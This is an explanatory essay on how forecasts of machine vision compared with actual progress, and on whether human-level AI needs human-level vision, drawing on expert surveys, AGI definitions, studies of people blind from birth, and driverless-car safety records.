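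### A research team and five years

In the xkcd comic *Tasks*, a programmer says that checking whether a photograph was taken in a national park will take a few hours, but that checking whether it shows a bird will take "a research team and five years". A discussion on the fan-run wiki Explain xkcd dates the comic to 24 September 2014.

Within a month, the photo-sharing site Flickr had put up a web page that did both, as PetaPixel's *Flickr Responds to XKCD Challenge* (2014) reported. Flickr said it already had the technology. Its vision team had spent about a year on a convolutional network that turned each photograph into a short list of numbers. More than 1,000 small programs then each gave a yes or no answer about one kind of thing, such as birds. The team admitted that the results could still be better.

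The comic's forecast of five years was wrong as a date, because the task was already possible when the comic appeared in 2014, but it was not a bad estimate of the work involved. A team that started in 2009 would have needed the ImageNet photographs, released that year, and the methods behind AlexNet, and could have finished by 2014. The joke described the field as it had been a few years earlier, which suggests that news of the 2012 results was slow to reach other programmers. Ten years after the comic appeared, Willison (2024) wrote in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today* that the task was "trivially easy" with several kinds of freely available model. Merlin, an app from the Cornell Lab, can identify over 10,000 species of bird, which is a much harder task than the comic's.

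### Five per cent in twenty years

Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec in 1998, tried a different way of forecasting. From 2012 to 2017 he asked researchers he met at conferences and talks what share of the distance to human ability their subfield had covered in the past 20 years. He asked them to judge the field as it was conceived 20 years earlier, so that they wouldn't pick out whatever had gone well since. *AI Progress Estimate* reports about 15 answers, most of them 10% or less.

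Only one of the researchers surveyed worked on vision. In September 2014, ten days before the bird comic, Timothy Meese said that his field had come about 5% of the way to human level and that progress was slowing. But Meese studies the early stages of human vision, and it isn't clear what "human level" would mean for research on how people see. Nobody surveyed worked on machine vision, so the survey provides almost no evidence about it. The nearest subfield was robotic grasping, where Aaron Dollar put progress at under 1% but said it was speeding up.

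The best demonstration Hanson saw at a conference in the summer of 2012 was a machine vision program that described short, simple videos in a sentence. People judged 601 of its 2,247 descriptions (27%) to be true and 178 (8%) to describe something important in the video. Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive" given how hard the problem was.

Turning such answers into dates takes one division. A field that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years needs, at the same speed:

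20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years in all, or 380 more

By this method, the answers Hanson collected imply human-level AI in 2392, according to *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. The group asked nearly the same question in its 2016 survey, and those answers imply 2056. Experience explains part of the difference. Counting from 2020, answers from people with less than ten years in their field implied that human-level AI was 24 years away, while answers from the eight people with at least 20 years implied 142 years.

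Researchers with more experience were not necessarily better judges of the pace of progress. If most of the progress in a field is recent, someone who started 20 years ago averages a few fast years with many slow ones. Image recognition was an extreme case by 2016, since neural networks had transformed it in only four years. Extrapolating in a straight line from the previous two decades would have missed that change entirely. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. Their subfields included computer vision and visual perception, but AI Impacts did not publish separate results for these.

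Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already noticed that experts expected human-level AI in 30 or 40 years when asked directly, but that their reports of past progress implied it would take centuries. Even the shorter forecast would have been too long for naming objects and matching faces.

### Milestones in the expert surveys

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 with 738 researchers and in October 2023 with 2,778. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report both. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. (Another group's survey in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public", which is a stricter standard, so its dates are not comparable.)

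Three of the milestones concern vision directly:

- **Sorting unfamiliar objects.** After training on labelled pictures of some classes, the program must correctly group pictures from completely different ones. The 2016 median was about 2023.
- **Recognising an object seen once.** Given one picture of a platypus, the program must spot platypuses in nature photographs as well as a typical person would. The 2016 median was about 2025.
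- **Showing a scene from a new angle.** From a short video, the program must build a three-dimensional model good enough to make a realistic video from a substantially different angle, such as another route through a house. The 2016 median was about 2028.

The third milestone is the easiest to judge. In 2020 researchers in California published neural radiance fields, a method that learns a scene from a set of photographs and renders it from viewpoints not in the photographs. By 2023 such methods could produce convincing flights through a whole house. But they used a great many photographs, and the milestone allows only a short video. A method must also invent the parts of the house that the camera never saw, and the milestone's wording leaves unclear whether that is acceptable. I would count the milestone as mostly met, about five years before the median date.

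The first milestone requires correct grouping but doesn't specify a level of accuracy, so whether it was met by 2023 depends on how many mistakes one allows. Since about 2015, face recognition programs have grouped photographs of people they were not trained on, and encoders trained on unlabeled pictures do something similar for objects.

The platypus test sets a clear standard, the typical person, but it has become hard to run. A model trained on billions of pictures from the internet has many platypuses in its training data, along with nearly everything else a tester could photograph. A fair test would need objects that are new to the model, and people to compare it with.

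In 2023 researchers expected all three milestones to be feasible within ten years. Grace and colleagues kept every old milestone on the list, whether or not they thought AI had already met it. Forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016 had moved later, which is surprising after six or seven years of rapid progress. Respondents may have raised their standards, or they may not have followed work outside their own subfield. Each answered questions about only four tasks, which could easily fall outside that subfield.

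### Whether the errors run one way

The table only weakly supports the first half of the claim that forecasts of machine vision were too early before 2012 and too late afterwards. The evidence for that half is the famous Summer Vision Project memo and a date inferred from Moravec's speeds. Both were too early by a wide margin, but Moravec's explicit forecasts of hardware were accurate or too late.

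The second half holds up better for tasks that involve only looking. The bird forecast and the new-angle forecast were too late. In hindsight, Karpathy looks too pessimistic, and so does Hanson's extrapolation if one applies it to vision. The forecast for folding laundry was too early. In 2016 the median researcher expected it in about six years, but the robots that companies showed folding clothes in 2024 and 2025 were still slower than a practised person.

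Selective memory makes any such pattern look stronger than it is. People remember the 1966 memo because it was so wrong, and the comic because Flickr answered it so quickly. Few people would have remembered an accurate forecast, such as one from 1995 that machines would name objects in photographs by 2012.

Recent forecasts on other subjects do not show a consistent bias either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel expected AI to reach 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of years would not have corrected all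 of these forecasts.

A more plausible explanation is that forecasters expected progress to continue at the pace they had recently seen. Papert's group had seen computers start to do algebra and play chess within a decade. Karpathy and xkcd's Randall Munroe were writing after more than 40 years in which machine vision had barely worked. Both expectations were reasonable, but extending either trend could not have predicted the jump in 2012.

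### Which abilities came first

Moravec also forecast the order in which machines would catch up with humans. He imagined a "landscape of human competence" with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared computers to a rising flood that had covered the lowlands about 50 years earlier and had just reached the foothills. At that rate, the flood would cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2048. It is too early to judge that date.

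He treated seeing as part of hand-eye coordination rather than labeling it separately, but computers soon became better at recognizing objects than robots were at handling them. By October 2014, the month of Flickr's bird page, a computer could name the bread in a photograph with fair reliability. That month, AI researcher D. Scott Phoenix ironically told *Science* that anyone who wanted to see the state of the art in machine vision should watch a video of a robot making a sandwich. *Helping robots see the big picture* (Bohannon, 2014) reports that the robot finally got hold of a slice of bread and dropped it on the toaster.

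The surveyed researchers expected almost the reverse of Moravec's order. In 2016 their median forecasts were about 2022 for folding laundry, about 2050 for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition, and about 2059 for proving theorems fit for top journals. In 2023 they still expected robots to fold laundry, and even to assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, before AI matched the best Putnam entrants. They also expected a robot to wire a new house before AI routinely produced publishable theorems.

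A roboticist in 1998 predicted better than thousands of AI researchers 25 years later whether mathematics or manual work would come first. Mathematics did. By 2026 AI systems had passed the Putnam standard, more than 20 years ahead of the 2016 median forecast, and had proved well-known conjectures that had been open for decades. The theorem milestone also requires the program to think up the theorems itself, so whether AI has fully met it is debatable. No robot can yet wire a house from a one-sentence request.

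The rest of Moravec's landscape fits less well. He had reason to place theorem proving beside chess, because in 1996 a program settled a 60-year-old conjecture in algebra after running for five weeks. Yet research mathematics in general remained beyond machines until the mid-2020s, about a decade after they learned to name objects and match strangers' faces. Machines also learned to converse, which is surely a large part of social interaction, before they had mastered most of the foothills. "Theorem proving" covers everything from one well-chosen algebra problem to the hardest questions in mathematics, and "social interaction" is broader still, so a defender of the landscape could move either label up or down to fit. Hand-eye coordination is the one peak that machines clearly haven't mastered, although the visual part, finding and naming the object to be grasped, no longer looks like the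 harder one.

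## Does human-level intelligence need human-level vision?

By late 2026, AI systems were proving famous theorems but still miscounting the objects in crowded pictures. Whether the miscounting matters depends on what it means for intelligence to need vision. It might mean that a machine with poor sight shouldn't be called human-level, whatever else it can do. It might also mean that a machine can't learn enough about the world without seeing it, or that weak vision is slowing AI progress in general. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a machine could learn all it needs from text and still fail a definition that includes sight.

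### Vision in definitions of general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by finding which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to a total of 100.

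| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

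GPT-4's zero for vision must refer to the text-only version that the public first used, since OpenAI had already shown GPT-4 explaining a photograph. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points for perception, 2 of the 3 for making images and videos, and none of the 3 combined points for visual reasoning and scanning a complex picture, such as a maze. Half of its vision score therefore came from making images and videos, which most people would not call seeing.

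Perfect vision would not have brought GPT-5 close to 100. It would have added 6 points for visual processing and 3 for visual working memory, such as remembering a set of images:

57 + 6 + 3 = 66

A few of the reasoning and speed tests also use pictures, but the largest gap was in long-term memory. These scores are from October 2025, and the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed only these two models in August 2026.

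Under this definition, an adult blind from birth would score zero on visual processing and visual working memory, and so could get at most 86 overall, however brilliant they were. Nobody would conclude that such a person lacks human-level intelligence. It is reasonable to measure how much of the usual human range of abilities a system covers, but the score can't show that intelligence requires every part of that range.

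Equal weights cause a different problem. Reynolds points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) that a system could earn 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything new. Similarly, a system that was perfect at everything except vision would score 90 or slightly less. That sounds nearly complete, but it would poorly describe a household robot that couldn't find the kettle. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend reporting the ten scores separately.

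Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) are less strict about sight in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind. They also list ten faculties, including perception. They would test a system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education on the same tasks, then report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. In their view, a system that lags behind people in any faculty fails to match the generality of human intelligence. But they add in a footnote that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, though each is likely to help. They also treat text as a separate sense, because a language model takes in characters directly, without seeing them.

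Other definitions are limited to work. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so vision matters only where that work requires it. Under the "Levels of AGI" table, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a system is general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes a trial lasting several days in which a judge sets work tasks for a machine or a skilled professional to carry out through a computer with a web browser and Zoom. A candidate would have to cope with screens and faces, but not with physical settings such as a dark warehouse.

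Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sets the lowest bar for human-level ability, but his test may be the hardest for vision. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, his "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically can, and teams of people must fail to find a weak point after months of searching. Errors in counting crowded objects are easy to find. A system could therefore do most office work, and so come close to OpenAI's definition, but fail Legg's test because it miscounts the rings in a picture.

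### Symbols that refer only to other symbols

The argument that machines need senses to understand anything is older than language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each unknown word is defined by other unknown words. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually decipher it, because they know what sorts of things people talk about, but someone with no first language would keep going from one meaningless definition to another. Harnad thought that a computer program that only manipulated symbols was in this second position, and he called the difficulty the symbol grounding problem.

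Harnad's solution was to connect some of the words to the senses. The system would keep copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors, which is enough to judge that two horses look different. It would also learn which features distinguish horses from everything else, such as mules, and attach the name "horse" to those features. It could then learn many other words from descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence that a zebra looks like a striped horse, and will recognise the first one they see. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the distinguishing features, and networks such as AlexNet later did this for a thousand categories.

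Few words have to be learned by means other than definitions, because a reader who knows those few could learn the rest from a dictionary. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) found that about a tenth of a dictionary's words are enough to define all the others, and that some sets half that size also work. The words in these smaller sets tend to be concrete ones that children learn early.

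Harnad's argument requires senses, but not sight in particular. A blind child can connect "horse" to a smell, a warm flank and the sound of hooves. The argument also concerns a kind of program that is no longer typical. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad was criticizing only symbolic AI, in which people write the symbols and the rules. A language model instead learns lists of numbers from the way people use words. The paper argues that these lists raise a grounding problem of their own, but that adding pictures or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve it.

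A defender of Harnad can answer that good performance proves nothing, because Harnad asked whether the symbols mean anything to the machine itself. He discusses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a program gives perfect answers without understanding them. Test scores can't refute that view, but it leaves open the possibility that a machine without senses could do everything a person does with words. That possibility is what matters for forecasting what machines will be able to do.

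### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, who developed some of the first convolutional networks, makes an argument that tests can settle more easily. He thinks text carries too little information for a machine to learn how the world works. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records one version of his sum. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye has about a million nerve fibres, which LeCun assumed carry 10 bytes a second each:

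16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A large language model of the time had trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which are words or pieces of words, at roughly two bytes each:

10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

The child has taken in more than 50 times as much, although a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish the text.

The factor of 50 depends heavily on the assumed 10 bytes per fibre. In later talks LeCun used one byte, which lowers the child's total to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. That agrees better with the physiology. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second, or a little over one byte per fibre. Meanwhile, the estimate for text has grown. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives LeCun's figure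 for all the text on the internet as about 10¹⁴ bytes. With both changes, the child's visual data and the internet's text are about equal in size.

LeCun also argues that video is full of repetition that a learner can use, because what happens in one moment helps to predict the next, as when a dropped cup falls. His research aims to exploit this. A program that tries to predict every pixel of the next video frame produces a blur, because it can't predict what will come into view as the camera turns. LeCun's alternative, called JEPA, predicts a simplified description of the scene and leaves out unpredictable details.

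Some evidence supported his view in 2025. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reported that models did only slightly better than chance when they watched videos and had to say whether the events were physically possible. The models had trained on images as well as text, so the result suggests that pictures alone don't teach physics either, at least not in the way companies then used them.

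A reply to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises two objections to this kind of comparison. It should include the images that models train on, and it should include blind and deafblind people. The images alone change the picture a good deal. CLIP learned from 400 million photographs, and at 224 by 224 pixels in three colours each one contains 150,528 numbers:

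400,000,000 × 150,528 ≈ 6 × 10¹³

At one byte per number, that gives a model from 2021 half of the four-year-old's total on the lower estimate. The comparison is rough, because the retina compresses its signal before sending it and a photograph shows no movement. Still, it is hard to argue that current multimodal models fall short of a child because they have received less visual data.

### What people blind from birth know about appearance

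The more serious objection is that a child born blind receives none of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data but normally grows up with ordinary intelligence. *Concepts is All You Need* (2023) bases an AI design on this, called the "Helen Hawking" model after Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who could hardly move. Such an AI would think well but have very limited senses and little more than a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The paper concedes that the AI might be limited by its lack of depth perception, because even blind people learn about depth through touch and sound. Keller is also an imperfect example, because she could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

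Studies of people blind from birth give better evidence, and they show that blind people know a surprising amount about how things look. In 2019, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. Both groups distinguished "peek" from "stare" and "sparkle" from "glow" in much the same way.

Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked blind and sighted people in the same year about the appearance of animals. The two groups largely agreed about size and shape, and agreed least about colour. If blind people learned such facts by being told them, they would probably have agreed with sighted people most about colour, because it is the easiest of these to put into words. They seem instead to have inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, reasoning, for example, that a bird they had never touched must have feathers.

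Blind participants in a 2021 study by Kim and colleagues had learned how colour works, though they had missed some of the facts about it. They were less likely than sighted participants to give the usual colour of a common object. But they understood equally well that two lemons probably share a colour while two cars may not, and that a stop sign has its colour for a reason. They applied the same reasoning to invented objects on an imaginary island.

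Knowing about appearance is different from being able to see. In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues tested five young people in India just after surgery gave them sight for the first time. They could match one toy-like block to another by sight about 92% of the time. When they felt a block and then had to pick it out by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Years of handling objects had taught them a great deal about shapes, but not what those shapes looked like. Some of them improved greatly within days.

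This evidence refutes the claim that intelligence needs sight, but it is compatible with a broader version of LeCun's argument, that intelligence needs some contact with the world. Blind children reach, crawl, bump into furniture and hear where voices come from, while a language model does none of these things.

### What models learn from text alone

Models trained only on text can learn something about the world, including how colours relate. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the numbers that such models use to represent colour words with a standard map of how people perceive colours. Words for similar colours tended to have similar numbers, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. People use "orange" and "red" in similar contexts often enough for models to pick up the similarity from text.

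Text also contains a good deal of geography. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained simple probes on the internal numbers of Llama 2, a text-only model, and the probes could read off the approximate latitude and longitude of places. As with the probes on vision encoders, this shows that the model contains the information, but not that it uses it. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested use more directly in 2022. They gave GPT-3 small grids typed out as characters, with examples of which positions counted as "left" or "right", and it could then apply such words to new grids. The largest version did far better than the smaller ones.

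Language models learn some properties of things from text better than others. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from language models. The models' ratings matched people's well on properties such as how pleasant a thing is, less well on how much people experience it through sight or smell, and least on which parts of the body they use with it. Models also trained on images matched people better on the visual properties. This suggests that sight adds something that text leaves out, though much less than Harnad's dictionary would suggest.

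A good reply to all of these findings is that text records what sighted people noticed, so a model that learns from it relies on their sight. A blind person's knowledge of colour does too. The machine itself doesn't need to see things that people have already written about at length, but text won't help it with a particular room that nobody has described.

### The record of 2026

AI progress did not slow while models still couldn't count blocks, as it should have if weak vision held back AI in general. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Proofs consist of text and symbols, and some mathematicians have long worked without sight. Lev Pontryagin, one of the leading topologists of the twentieth century, lost his sight at 14. Bernard Morin, blind from the age of six, helped to work out how to turn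 a sphere inside out, a problem that sighted people find almost impossible to picture.

AI research is a more telling case, because faster AI research would speed up everything else. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's models were not especially good at vision during those months. Fable 5 was far behind GPT-6 Astra at finding objects in crowded pictures, and it solved hardly any of the ActiveVision puzzles. If poor vision seriously slowed AI research, one would expect to see the effect at Anthropic.

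The case for vision as a bottleneck was stronger a year earlier. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott, one of whom helped write the ten-part definition, named vision and continual learning as the largest remaining gaps. They pointed to a visual IQ test that involves completing a pattern of shapes. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a verbal description instead of the picture. With the description they beat most people, so their reasoning was good enough and poor vision had lowered their scores.

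Khoja and Hiscott's second example is weaker. Models did much worse on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids, when an engineer enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic. Khoja and Hiscott took this as a failure of perception. But programmers usually give models these grids as rows of numbers, so a larger grid means a longer text, and the drop may have had little to do with sight. The test is also no longer much of an obstacle, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, in November 2026.

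Khoja and Hiscott did not expect vision to delay progress for long. They thought ordinary engineering would fix its weaknesses, whereas continual learning would take a breakthrough. On a set of spatial puzzles, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5, 15 months later, scored 70.8%. People scored 88.9%. Khoja put the chance of a public model scoring above 95 on the definition at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

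AI's results in mathematics and programming in 2026 show that it can advance very far in text-based work while its vision lags. They are not evidence about other kinds of work, because a machine can do mathematics and programming without looking at anything. But they do make it harder to argue that vision must come first, because a system that can do AI research can work on vision too.

### Work that depends on sight

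AI agents have quickly improved at using computers, a task that seemed to require better vision because people do it by looking at a screen. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that poor visual reasoning limited what agents could do in complex digital environments. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 everyday tasks in real desktop programs, the best model completed about 12% of the tasks in April 2024, while people completed about 72%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test. Screens are easier to interpret than most scenes because they are flat, sharp and largely text. Agents can also often read a web page's code instead of looking at the page.

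Robots have no such alternative. Rasheed and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored 82.3 on questions about what a robot sees and should do, slightly above the 78.5 of an earlier leading model. It succeeded in 78% of attempts to navigate to a goal, the best of six models, while Kimi K3 succeeded in 48%. A delivery robot that failed to complete more than one trip in five would not stay in service. *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) placed robots in general between the first and second of five levels, where the first means helping with a few elementary tasks and the fifth means doing any task without human intervention.

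Those results depend on more than vision. Picking up a wet glass also takes touch, fine motor control and a quick response when it slips. A robot with perfect vision and today's hands would still drop things, and robots that fold laundry slowly can generally see the clothes well enough, so their slowness has other causes.

In laboratories, the need for sight depends on how the work is organised. Current models would be poor at judging cells under a microscope. On microscope images, GPT-6 Astra scored less than half as much as a specialist program. Rasheed and colleagues noticed that models could often find and outline a cell nucleus but couldn't identify its type, so at least part of the problem was a lack of expertise. Automated laboratories avoid much of the need for sight, because their robots move plates between known positions and their instruments produce numbers. In February 2026 OpenAI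 and the company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which GPT-5, working from measurements rather than images, chose more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for such a laboratory to test and lowered the cost of making a protein by 40%.

Engineers can do this wherever they control the surroundings. They can't do it in a stranger's kitchen or on a public road.

### Cars with a sense that people lack

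Driving depends on sight more than almost any other common job, and carmakers disagree about whether human-like sight is enough. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, fits its driverless taxis with cameras, radar and lidar. A lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times the reflections. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so for an object 60 metres away the pulse covers 120 metres there and back:

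120 metres ÷ 0.3 metres per nanosecond = 400 nanoseconds

Lidar directly measures distances in many directions to produce a three-dimensional map, in daylight or darkness. The best multimodal models are still bad at estimating these distances from pictures. Burnell and colleagues mention lidar as an ability that AI systems have and people don't.

Tesla's cars drive using only cameras. Elon Musk, who runs the company, argues that people drive with their eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough, and that extra sensors cause trouble when they disagree. Crash data give his argument some support. A large American study, published by the government in 2015, attributed about 41% of drivers' critical errors to recognition failures, mostly inattention and distraction, and another third to bad decisions. A camera-only car that always watched the road could therefore be safer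 than a human driver even if it saw no better.

The published safety record favours the cars with lidar, but it can't show that lidar is the reason. By June 2025 Waymo's taxis had covered 96 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By the company's own analysis, they had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 80% fewer with any injury. For Tesla's taxi service in Austin there is far less to go on. Up to January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes there to federal regulators, and the trade site Electrek estimated the distance driven at about 800,000 miles:

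800,000 miles ÷ 14 crashes ≈ 57,000 miles per crash

Tesla's 14 crashes in 800,000 miles look bad, especially as most of the cars carried an employee who could intervene, but the count includes minor bumps, which Waymo's injury figures leave out. Tesla also withheld the descriptions that would show who was at fault. The distance is too short to estimate the rate of serious-injury crashes. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.23 of these per million miles, so an average driver would be expected to have only 0.2 in 800,000 miles.

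The two companies differ in much besides lidar. Waymo also uses radar and detailed maps, operates in a limited area, and spent many more years testing. To isolate the effect of lidar, researchers would need to switch it off in a Waymo car, retrain the software and count the crashes. No company has published the results of a similar test.

In October 2024 the American road safety regulator opened an investigation into 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Sun glare can blind a camera, as it can a driver, but it affects lidar much less because lidar supplies its own light. Fog and heavy rain scatter laser light too, which is one reason Waymo adds radar.

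An extra sense such as lidar doesn't give a machine understanding. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. A school bus is about the easiest object on the road for lidar to detect, and the taxis had measured their distance from the buses accurately.
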